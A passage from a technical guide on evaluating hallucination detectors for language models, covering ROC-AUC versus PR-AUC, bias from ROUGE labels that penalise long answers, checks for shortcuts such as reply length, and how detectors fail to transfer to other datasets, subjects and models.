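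Comparing two detectors takes even more data. If their true ROC-AUCs are 0.75 and 0.80, then by Hanley and McNeil's method, you need 565 hallucinated and 565 sound replies for each detector to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This assumes the detectors are tested on different replies. Testing both on the same replies takes fewer, because an unusually difficult reply affects both results.

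The formula assumes that replies are independent, but replies from the same chat are not. A bootstrap that resamples whole conversations accounts for this. With AuthenHallu, for example, a program would draw 400 conversations at random from the 400, allowing repeats, and include both replies from each draw. It would compute the ROC-AUC, repeat the process 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of results. To compare two detectors, the program would compute both ROC-AUCs on each resample and record the difference. None of these intervals accounts for wrong labels or a change in the kind of conversation.

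### When pooling creates the result

A risk score can have a high ROC-AUC on a test set that mixes topics, even if it can't separate hallucinated replies from sound ones within any single topic. Suppose a test set has 100 replies about arithmetic, of which 80 are hallucinated, and 100 replies from casual chat, of which 20 are. The detector gives every arithmetic reply 0.9 and every casual reply 0.1. Within each topic all the scores are tied, so the ROC-AUC is 0.50. Across the whole test set, 80 of the 100 hallucinated replies have the high score, compared with 20 of the 100 sound ones, so the ROC-AUC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.20) / 2, or 0.80.

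Real datasets can produce the same effect. AuthenHallu's hallucination rates are 60% for maths and 14% for casual conversation, so a score that only distinguished these topics would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.75 on an equal mixture of the two. Mixing models or tasks can also produce this effect, as in RAGTruth, a benchmark of replies based on supplied documents.

Recognising a risky topic is useful if the operator wants to send all arithmetic questions to a calculator, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide which ten of 100 arithmetic answers to check.

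Pooling can also make a good detector look worse. If one chatbot's hallucinated replies score 0.9 and its sound ones 0.7, while another chatbot's score 0.5 and 0.3, the detector separates hallucinated from sound replies perfectly for each chatbot. But if the four sets of replies are equal in size, the pooled ROC-AUC is only 0.75, because the first chatbot's sound replies outscore the second one's hallucinations. A builder can avoid both distortions by calculating ROC-AUC separately for each topic, task and model, or by counting only pairs of replies from the same group.

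### The dispute over PR-AUC

Many researchers recommend PR-AUC instead when hallucinations are rare. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Average precision, the usual estimate of this area, is the mean of the precisions calculated from the top of the ranked list down to each hallucinated reply. For the ten replies, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, and their mean is 0.75.

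The similarity to 0.79 is a coincidence, because the two measures have different baselines. A random ranking has an expected PR-AUC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.40 here. In the endoscopy benchmark, RadFlag's PR-AUC on MedGemma-4B was 0.73, below the 0.765 expected from a random ranking at that model's hallucination rate of 76.5%. This was RadFlag's highest PR-AUC on any of the five models, although its ROC-AUC was lowest there.

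Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for using precision. They compare two sets of 20 cases, one with ten positives and the other with five. The classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% in both sets, so its point on the ROC plot is the same. But its precision falls from 60% in the first set to 33% in the second, and they argue that someone looking only at the ROC plot would miss this. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when there are very many negatives.

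A hallucination detector can have a much higher ROC-AUC than PR-AUC. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes a detector that uses internal states to find the tokens where a hallucination begins, which are about 2.4% of all tokens. A simple baseline had a ROC-AUC of 0.900 but a PR-AUC of only 0.330. The best PR-AUC was 0.362, which the paper treats as its main result because ROC-AUC can look too optimistic when one class is rare.

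Richardson and colleagues reject that explanation. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. As positives became rarer, the typical ROC-AUC stayed constant while the PR-AUC changed drastically. The same pattern appears in the ten replies if each sound reply is included twice. The ROC-AUC remains 0.79, but average precision drops from 0.75 to 0.63. Adding the six easy "You're welcome!" replies instead raises the ROC-AUC to 0.90 and leaves average precision at 0.75. So PR-AUC does have an advantage when a test set contains many trivial sound replies, but this is because those replies are easy, not because the classes are imbalanced.

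There is no simple way to remove the effect of prevalence from PR-AUC. Richardson and colleagues tried dividing by the chance level, subtracting it and rescaling the result, and prevalence still affected the PR-AUC each time. *External Observers May See More Clearly* describes its PR-AUC of 0.362 as a 15-fold improvement on chance, but in a balanced test, where chance is 0.5, even a perfect detector could achieve only a twofold improvement. Such ratios therefore can't be used to compare results between datasets.

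McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that ROC-AUC and PR-AUC differ in how much they reward correcting each ranking mistake. In the ten-reply example, swapping the sound reply at 0.8 with the hallucinated one at 0.7 raises PR-AUC, measured as average precision, by 0.083. Swapping the sound reply at 0.4 with the hallucinated one at 0.3 raises it by 0.024. Either swap raises ROC-AUC by 0.042. PR-AUC gives more weight to the top of the list, which is appropriate if reviewers will read only the highest-scoring replies. Where a missed hallucination could do serious harm, as in medical advice, low-scoring hallucinations matter more, and McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC-AUC.

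They also found that choosing a model by PR-AUC can favour groups with high prevalence. They simulated one group with 5% positives and another with 1%, then repeatedly chose the best of 15 small random changes to the ranking. Choosing by ROC-AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by PR-AUC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. The effect was milder in their tests on real data. For a chatbot, choosing a detector by PR-AUC could similarly improve detection on maths questions but worsen it on topics where errors are rarer.

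McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claim PR-AUC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. Van Calster and colleagues write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", but acknowledge that it doesn't show whether a model is useful.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number for two purposes. ROC-AUC is better for comparing detectors across datasets with different hallucination rates. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that operators need to know precision, but operators can't work out the precision to expect at 3% prevalence from a PR-AUC measured on a balanced benchmark. They can calculate it from the expected prevalence and the recall and false positive rate at the chosen threshold. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition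 to detect early abnormal growths in the oesophagus, points out that neither ROC-AUC nor PR-AUC shows the burden of false alarms.

### What to report beside ROC-AUC

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting ROC-AUC alongside a calibration plot, a plot of the scores for each class, and a measure that accounts for the consequences of errors. Those consequences should be considered when choosing a threshold. A report on a hallucination detector should also give the figures in this table, which uses an invented detector as an example.

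| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence used and time of scoring | Visible conversation, up to the end of the reply |
| Test data | 1,000 replies from 500 chats; 314 hallucinated, 686 sound |
| ROC-AUC with its interval | 0.83 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.87, from resampling conversations) |
| ROC-AUC within groups | 0.68 for maths, 0.80 for other topics |
| Rates at the proposed threshold | Recall 70%, false positive rate 20% |
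| Recall at a low false positive rate | 17% at a false positive rate of 1% |
| Precision in the test and in expected use | 62% in the test; 10% if 3% of live replies are hallucinated |
| Calibration | Average score 0.41, although 31% of replies were hallucinated; plot attached |

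## Checking whether reply length or another shortcut does the work

A detector can do well on all of these measures while doing little more than tracking reply length. The measures show how closely its scores match the labels in one dataset. A shortcut, such as a difference in length between the two classes, can produce that match even if the scores have nothing to do with truth. Length is the first shortcut to check because it affects the scores of many detectors and some of the labels that researchers test them against.

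### Labels that penalise long answers

Researchers often label answers automatically by comparing each one with a reference answer. They commonly use ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures designed for grading summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It then combines the share of the answer's words in that sequence and the share of the reference's words in it into an F1 score. Researchers label answers that score below a cut-off, such as 0.3, as "hallucinated".

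Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give an example of ROUGE mislabeling a correct answer. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so only one of the model's twelve words matches. The F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. Against a one-word reference, a correct answer of *n* words scores at most 2/(*n* + 1), so every answer longer than five words counts as a hallucination. ROUGE can also pass a false answer, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

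### The same detectors under two kinds of label

Janiak and colleagues tested how much such labels matter. They put questions from three datasets to two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The questions were 3,610 real Google searches from NQ-Open, 3,842 quiz questions from TriviaQA and 4,150 reading-test questions from SQuAD, given without their passages. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

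Three people then judged 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, chosen to include many on which the two labelling methods disagreed. Both methods had a recall of 0.957, but ROUGE had a precision of 0.401 and the judge model 0.736. These figures imply that 70 of the answers were hallucinated and that each method caught 67 of them. ROUGE also wrongly flagged 100 of the 130 sound answers, while the judge wrongly flagged 24. (One passage of the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision, which contradicts these figures.) Both error rates are probably higher than in an ordinary sample, because hard cases were over-represented. Still, across all of NQ-Open, ROUGE counted only 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct when the prompt contained no examples, and the judge counted 39.0%.

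The next table gives each score's ROC-AUC on those answers, averaged over the three question sets. Answer length is the only conversation feature among the scores, since the others need token probabilities, internal states or extra samples.

| Score | Evidence used | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings in ten sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
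| Perplexity | Token probabilities, averaged over the answer | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Token probabilities in ten samples | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Eigenscore | Internal states in ten samples | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | Internal states | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | Internal states | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
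| Length | The answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Average length | Ten samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |
| Variation in length | Ten samples | 0.711 | 0.675 | 0.556 | 0.530 |

Under ROUGE labels, answer length scored higher than all six detectors for both models. Under the judge's labels, its score fell to 0.64, and semantic entropy scored highest. Among the detectors, perplexity's score fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure, but relative to the original figure the drop is 31%. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent ability to detect hallucinations.

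Some of the lower figures may still be too high. Of the 108 separate ROC-AUCs behind the table, 14 lie between 0.50 and 0.525 and none lies below 0.5, which would be unlikely unless the researchers chose the direction of each score after seeing the results.

When the prompt included five examples of short answers, length did better under the judge's labels, scoring 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. The average length of ten samples reached 0.721 and 0.713. Semantic entropy, the best detector, was a little better on average, at 0.773 and 0.732. Refusals probably helped length with Llama, which declined 692 of the NQ-Open questions. The judge labeled those refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information" is longer than a short answer such as "Paris". Mistral refused far less often, so refusals can't explain most of its result.

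In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no facts. The ROC-AUC under ROUGE labels rose anyway:

| Question set | Original | One repetition | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Extra words lower an answer's ROUGE score and can also change the detector's score, so the two scores agree more often even though the answers are no easier to verify.

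### How a shared dependence on length inflates ROC-AUC

Random label errors move a measured ROC-AUC towards 0.5, but errors that depend on length can raise it. Suppose a test has 50 true answers and 50 false ones, and half of each kind are long. Length is then unrelated to truth, and its real ROC-AUC is 0.5. An automatic labeller labels every false answer and every short true answer correctly, but it marks 20 of the 25 long true answers as false, so length appears to predict falsehood.

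| Label | Long answers | Short answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Sound | 5 | 25 | 30 |

With these biased labels, a detector that flags every long answer has an apparent recall of 45/70 and a false positive rate of 5/30, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.74. Its ROC-AUC would have stayed at 0.5 if the same 20 labeling errors had fallen equally on long and short true answers. A detector that gave every false answer a high score and every true one a low score would see its ROC-AUC drop from 1.00 to 0.86.

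Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved the general result that a detector's measured ROC-AUC will be too high if the labeller tends to mark wrong answers as correct when the detector's confidence is high, and correct answers as wrong when it is low. If the errors follow the opposite pattern, the measured ROC-AUC will be too low. The errors can relate differently to each detector's confidence, so the ranking of detectors can change too.

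Many detectors depend on length because of how they calculate their scores. One common score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of risk. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for an answer of five tokens and 0.04 for one of thirty, so the longer answer is scored as riskier even though the model gave every token the same probability. Perplexity avoids this effect by averaging over tokens, but it can still vary with length for other reasons.

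Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling answers, using eight detection methods, four models and four question sets. Length baselines were competitive when labels came from word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, but ranked last when labels came from language-model judges. Four people also judged each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and the language-model judges agreed with them more than the other labelling methods did.

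Judge models can share other biases with a detector. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model both to label answers and to score them could make errors in the labels and scores coincide. If the same language model rates the conversation features and supplies the labels, a bias toward confident prose could affect both and inflate the detector's test results.

### When long answers really are riskier

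Length still predicted hallucinations better than chance under the judge's labels, so biased labels can't be the whole explanation. Longer answers may really contain more errors. Janiak and colleagues tested this by asking a model the same questions and instructing it to write answers of different lengths.

| Instruction | Answers judged correct | Average length, wrong answers compared with correct ones |
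|---|---|---|
| Concise | 69.7% | 2.2 times |
| Short | 69.8% | 2.1 times |
| Regular | 63.4% | 1.35 times |
| Long | 60.4% | Equal |

Accuracy fell by about nine percentage points when the instructions asked for long answers instead of concise ones, which suggests that writing more causes some errors. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the judge may grade long answers differently. It also compared answers with references that cover only the question asked, so it could miss false details added around a correct answer.

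The last column matters more for a detector. The model made the most errors under the long instruction, yet length hardly separated right answers from wrong ones because both were equally long. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model follows a request for brevity more reliably when it is confident. If so, length is a sign of uncertainty only when the model has some freedom to choose it. An operator who instructs a chatbot to write three paragraphs every time would lose most of the signal from length, and weights fitted on replies of unrestricted length would be wrong for that chatbot.

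The wording of a question can also make answers both longer and less accurate. When the researchers made TriviaQA questions vague or indirect, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.4% and answers became longer. When they instead added a paragraph containing the right answer and some misleading details, answers became slightly longer but accuracy barely changed, at 67.1%. If vagueness is the cause, an operator can use a feature that measures it directly to spot the risk before the model answers.

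Janiak and colleagues also found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval are longer than true ones, and took this as a sign that the pattern is general. This evidence is weak because HaluEval's true and false answers come from different sources, which could explain the difference in length.

To distinguish biased labels from real risk, a builder can have people fact-check 100 long replies and 100 short ones, drawn at random from each group. The automatic labeller is biased if it flags, say, 40% of the accurate long replies as hallucinated but only 5% of the accurate short ones. Long replies do carry more risk if the human checkers also find more hallucinations in them. Both can be true at once, as they seem to be in the question-answering tests. Counting the claims in each reply then shows whether long replies are riskier only because they make more claims.

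### Editing the reasoning and the final answer

Other shortcuts are harder to see than length. Some detectors are meant to judge the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven existing detectors rely on the final answer instead. All seven use only text and compare ten sampled solutions to each problem. Five models attempted the problems, which covered competition maths, graduate-level science, objects that people swap with one another, and claims about cause and effect.

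The researchers made two edits. FORCE replaces the final answer in every solution with the correct one, in uniform wording, and leaves the steps unchanged. REMOVE deletes the lines that state the answer. Each problem keeps the label given to the model's original answer, so a detector that relies on the steps should still work after either edit.

Several did not. One baseline measures how often the ten samples give an identical answer. Its ROC-AUC under FORCE was 0.50 in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, which was inevitable because that edit had made all the answers identical. The results for RACE are more informative because it also considers how consistent the reasoning is. With Gemma-3-27B, RACE scored 0.76 on the swapped objects under FORCE and 0.55 under REMOVE. On the science questions, it scored 0.24 under FORCE, which means its ranking was mostly backwards, and 0.59 under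 REMOVE.

Comparing final answers makes sense if the goal is to find wrong answers. It becomes a shortcut when users believe the detector checks the reasoning, or when they apply it to replies without a single final answer. The labels also record only whether the original answer was right, so a reply can be labeled wrong even if its reasoning was sound until a slip at the end.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also built TRACT, a scorer that uses eleven simple features of wording and layout, including question marks, colons, words per step, a rise in hedging from the first step to the last, and vocabulary overlap between samples. Within each group of features, the weights are fixed and equal in size. For solutions with about 28 words per step, the formula gives less influence to the features whose meaning depends most on writing style.

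On unedited solutions, TRACT's average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.59 for Amazon's Nova Pro to 0.78 for Nvidia's Nemotron-30B. Under FORCE, it had the highest ROC-AUC of the eight methods in 17 of the 20 combinations. So simple wording features can compete with methods that need an extra language model, though in one combination they did worse than chance (0.45).

TRACT's stability under the edits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program discards answer lines before computing features. Even so, its ROC-AUC for Nemotron on the maths problems fell from 0.76 to 0.67 under FORCE and 0.63 under REMOVE. Several of its features also measure length, which these edits barely change, and difficult problems may lead to both long, hesitant solutions and wrong answers. The weights are also a concern. The risk score rises with the average number of words per step but falls with the length of the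 longest step, a combination that may suit these four problem sets better than others.

### Checks to run before trusting a score

A builder can look for shortcuts with five checks, starting with the easiest. The example here is the invented detector from the sample report, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 on 314 hallucinated and 686 sound replies. The limits below are rules of thumb, and the builder should choose them before seeing any results.

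The builder first scores each trivial feature on its own: words in the reply, turn number, count of digits, presence of a bulleted list, and the name of the model. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports that in CoSafe, a set of multi-turn safety conversations, every positive example has three user turns and every negative one has one, so turn count alone separates the classes perfectly. If a trivial feature has a ROC-AUC above 0.9, the builder should stop and find out how the dataset produced it. The builder should also stop if a trivial feature does about as well as the whole detector. For example, if length alone scores 0.81, the detector scores 0.83, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, the other features have not been shown to improve the detector. This check would have exposed the problem with the ROUGE labels,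 since length scored 0.934 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers.

Next, the builder matches each hallucinated reply with an unused sound reply that has the same turn number and a length within 10%, and drops replies without a match. Length and turn number alone should then give a ROC-AUC close to 0.5. Suppose 240 of the 314 hallucinated replies have matches and the detector's ROC-AUC on the pairs is 0.71. This is a fair estimate of what the detector adds beyond length and turn number, and the work can continue. If the confidence interval includes 0.5, there is no evidence that the detector adds anything. If fewer than half of the hallucinated replies have matches, the classes overlap too little for a fair test and the builder needs other data. Matching also removes any real link between length and hallucination, so the lower ROC-AUC on the pairs may understate how useful the detector is in practice.

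The third check is to measure ROC-AUC within each topic, task, model and source of replies, because a score that only tracks risky topics or, in RAGTruth, the task type can look good on a pooled test. The builder should stop if the detector is near chance in the groups that will make up most of its live use, even if the pooled figure is good. A group that contains only one class is an even clearer warning. In HaluEval's question-answering, dialogue and summary sets, no source of answers supplied both classes, so ROC-AUC within each source can't be computed, whatever features the detector uses.

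Removing features shows whether the suspicious ones are carrying the rest. The builder refits the weights each time, because deleting a feature from a finished formula leaves the others with weights chosen to work alongside it. Removing length alone can be misleading, since correlated features can take its place. For example:

| Features in the refitted detector | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.83 |
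| All except length | 0.82 |
| All except length, sentence count and number of specifics | 0.74 |
| Only length, sentence count and turn number | 0.79 |

The third row shows that the substitutes for length carried similar information, which is why length seems hardly to matter in the second. The deciding comparison is between the first and last rows. If the full detector isn't measurably better than the trivial one, the builder should either use the trivial one openly or find better features. It also helps to compute the correlation between the risk score and length among sound replies only. Eigenscore's formula contains no word count, but its correlation with length was 0.89 in Janiak and colleagues' tests on Mistral's answers, which included both sound and hallucinated ones.

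Finally, the builder edits replies without changing their truth, such as by repeating a sentence, turning a list into prose or adding a polite closing paragraph. The builder must edit both hallucinated and sound replies, or the edit itself becomes a shortcut. In the earlier logistic regression example, length had a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 60 words. Adding 60 words of pleasantries would multiply the odds by 1.65 and raise a score of 0.45 to 0.57, enough to cross a threshold of 0.50. If harmless edits change the decision on more than one reply in twenty, the builder should remove or cap the feature responsible, refit the weights and repeat all the checks.

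## Testing the weights on other data

All of these checks use the dataset the weights came from, so a detector can pass them and still fail on replies from another source. To test for this, the builder applies the weights unchanged to another dataset, task or model. Researchers have run many such tests on detectors that use a model's internal states and have often found ROC-AUCs close to 0.5. They have tested conversation features much less often.

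### One set of weights on two benchmarks

An invented example shows how good weights can become useless. A detector counts unsourced specifics and hedges. On benchmark A, hallucinated replies average 0.8 standard deviations more specifics than sound replies and 0.5 standard deviations more hedges. The two features are independent, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread in both classes. The best weights are then proportional to these differences, so the builder uses 0.8 for specifics and 0.5 for hedges.

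For weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and gaps *d*₁ and *d*₂,

ROC-AUC = Φ[(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂) / √(2(*w*₁² + *w*₂²))]

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. On A, the sum in the numerator is 0.64 + 0.25, or 0.89, and the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

On benchmark B, hallucinated replies again contain more specifics (a gap of 0.3) but fewer hedges (−0.5). This could happen if the model on A hedged when it was guessing, while the annotators on B accepted any guess that came with a "probably". The weights from A give 0.24 − 0.25 = −0.01, so the two features nearly cancel out.

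| Weights | ROC-AUC on A | ROC-AUC on B |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, fitted on A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Specifics only | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Both features, fitted on B | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The features contain information about hallucination on B, since new weights reach 0.66. Dropping the hedging feature lowers performance by 0.04 on A and raises it by 0.08 on B. Fitting on equal numbers of replies from both benchmarks gives nearly the same result, because the opposite gaps for hedging cancel and its weight falls to about zero.

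The relation between a feature and the label changed between A and B, and moving the threshold can't fix that. Other changes harm the ranking less. Suppose a new chatbot adds one standard deviation of specifics to every reply, hallucinated or sound. All the scores rise by the same amount and the ROC-AUC stays at 0.75, but a threshold that flagged 20% of sound replies on A would now flag about 50%. If only the prevalence of hallucinations changes, precision changes while the ROC-AUC, recall and false positive rate stay the same.

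A builder can detect changed inputs without labels by comparing the features' averages in the old and new replies, but needs labels from the new source to detect a change in how the features relate to hallucination. This relation can even reverse, as in HalluHard, where hallucination rates rose with turn number for cited answers and fell for coding.

### How RAGTruth made a detector look better than it was

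*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines several detectors that use a model's internal states, mainly ReDeEP, which is meant for replies based on a supplied document. ReDeEP measures how much the model attends to the document while writing, and how much the layers thought to hold its stored knowledge change its choice of words. Low attention to the document and a strong influence from stored knowledge both raise the risk score.

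ReDeEP had done well on RAGTruth, a benchmark of 17,790 human-labelled replies from six models to 2,965 prompts. Its three tasks are answering everyday questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data about it. ReDeEP's ROC-AUC on replies from Llama-2 7B was 0.73 overall, but Dubanowska and colleagues also calculated it for each task. The counts in the table follow from the precision and recall they report, and the intervals come from Hanley and McNeil's formula.

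| Task | Hallucinated test replies | ReDeEP's ROC-AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a business | 123 of 150 | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Answering questions | 52 of 150 | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| Summarising news | 51 of 150 | 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.67 |
| All three | 226 of 450 | 0.73 | 0.69 to 0.78 |

The pooled figure is higher than the figure for any single task because the business descriptions are hallucinated much more often than the other replies. To show how well a detector could do from this difference alone, the researchers wrote a rule that ignores the reply's text and labels every business description hallucinated and everything else sound. The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated replies and 27 of the 224 sound ones, for a ROC-AUC of 0.71. It reached 0.78 on replies from GPT-4 and 0.81 on those from Llama-2 13B, where ReDeEP reached 0.82.

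Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-2's last layer to recognise the business-description task, and it made no mistakes. This shows that the internal states contain information about the task, but not that ReDeEP relies on it. ReDeEP's weak performance within individual tasks is better evidence that it does. Its 0.40 on business descriptions could be chance, given how wide the intervals are, and it probably does detect something on questions.

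The researchers then tested transfer with logistic regression on the activations at the last token of each reply. Its ROC-AUC on RAGTruth was 0.80 overall and between 0.64 and 0.69 within tasks. With the same weights, the ROC-AUC was 0.51 on Llama-2's answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The same kind of probe trained on SQuAD reached 0.69. As with benchmark B, the data contained evidence of hallucinations that the weights from the first dataset didn't capture.

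This drop may be partly an artefact. The reported ROC-AUCs for logistic regression nearly always match its recall, which happens when recall is averaged over both classes and ROC-AUC is computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of graded scores. On SQuAD its F1 was only 0.33, which suggests that it put almost every answer in one class. A misplaced threshold would then account for some of the drop, and the ranking could be better than 0.51 implies. ReDeEP (0.52) and another detector, SAPLMA (0.55), also did poorly, though their figures don't have this pattern. The labelling also differed, since people judged the RAGTruth replies and a language model judged the SQuAD answers.

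A detector with no trained weights can also do worse on other data, because researchers still have to tune its settings on a particular dataset. With Llama-3 8B, ReDeEP had a ROC-AUC of 0.62 on Dolly, another collection of document-based replies, when its settings were tuned on Dolly, and 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth. The loss was smaller on RAGTruth, where ROC-AUC fell from 0.75 with settings tuned on RAGTruth to 0.72 with settings tuned on Dolly, possibly because differences between RAGTruth's tasks raise the pooled score with either settings.

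### Other subjects and question types

SQuAD resembles RAGTruth's question-answering task, so larger changes of subject might reduce performance at least as much. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six subjects, using up to 1,000 questions per subject. They measured how strongly each feed-forward neuron contributed as the model processed a question, then used logistic regression with an L1 penalty to select a small set of neurons that predicted wrong answers. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the five models.

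| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal holdings | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| School science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral judgements | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
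| Code vulnerabilities | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The classifiers averaged 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others. Relative to the chance level of 0.5, they lost more than three-quarters of their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Scores fell considerably for every model. The largest model had the smallest drop, but five models of similar size aren't enough to establish a trend.

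Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different neurons, but the classifiers may instead have learned the format of the answers. Legal holdings and school science transferred best to each other, and both are multiple-choice tests. For one model, Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on code had a ROC-AUC of 0.21 on moral judgements, so its ranking was strongly reversed. Suppose a model is more often wrong when it answers "yes" about code but more often wrong when it answers "no" about morals. A classifier that recognised only "yes" would then be slightly useful on code but would rank answers about morals in reverse. Subject and answer format changed together in this experiment, so it can't separate the two explanations.

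The labels also cover errors other than hallucination, such as misjudging the tone of a financial sentence, which doesn't involve inventing a fact. Some of the tests behind the averages had as few as 26 replies, so an extreme result on one test deserves less weight than the overall gap.

Training on more than one dataset helped little in an experiment by Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), who trained detectors on Gemma 3 12B with two of their three datasets and tested them on the third. Their paper, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, adds a few learned vectors to the model's input and trains them with an ordinary linear probe to make the model's internal states easier to classify. This usually worked on familiar data. For example, it raised Qwen3-8B's ROC-AUC on TriviaQA's quiz questions from 0.76 to 0.86.

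| Dataset left out of training | Linear probe | PEP |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA (medical multiple choice) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

PEP clearly beat the simpler probe on TriviaQA but did worse on arithmetic, so an improvement measured within one dataset is weak evidence that a method will do better elsewhere. Training on only two datasets, one of sums and one of medical exam questions, also gives a classifier little chance of learning which patterns persist across tasks.

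### Other models

Operators often replace the model behind a chatbot, so a detector may also have to work on an unfamiliar model. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on models from two families and tested them on models from a third. It covered eight models from the Llama, Ministral and Qwen families and seven benchmarks, including quiz questions, arithmetic, coding and using software tools. Averaged over the benchmarks, four earlier trained detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on each unfamiliar model, while the best method that needed no training scored between 0.71 and 0.74.

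The trained detectors failed because the thousandth number in one model's list of activations has no counterpart in another's, so a weight learned for it is meaningless on a different model. CHORD instead uses relations between activations, such as how far apart those for two words are or how much they differ between layers. Its training also repeatedly sets aside one of the known models to stand in for an unknown one. CHORD averaged 0.79 to 0.83 on the unfamiliar models. Without the set-aside step, its average on Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.79 to 0.71, no better than the best untrained method. These tests changed the model but kept the same kinds of question, so they are not evidence that CHORD would work on a new task.

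Other researchers have obtained good results across models without using relations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tested probes that included LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to the model that processes the text. Probes trained on one model's replies usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 of their normal ROC-AUC on the replies of four other models. The researchers passed the other models' text through the probe's own model and used its activations, so the numbering never changed. Mrykhin and Malykh did the same on TriviaQA. Most of their detectors did best on replies from their own model, but the largest detector was typically the best choice whichever model had written the answer.

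Detecting hallucinations with a second model works for closed models, since the operator needs only their text, but the second model must run on every reply. Conversation features don't require one. A feature such as word count is measured the same way for every model, but its relation to hallucination may differ between models. For example, models differ in how often they express doubt, so a weight for hedging can fail on a new model.

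### Tests of features in the visible text

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) compares five methods that need little computing power on HaluEval's three main tasks. All five check a reply against its source text. Three measure similarity in wording or meaning, the fourth uses a language-inference model, and the fifth is a weighted average of the inference score and one of the similarity scores. For each task, the researchers chose settings on 1,000 examples and tested the methods on 2,000 others.

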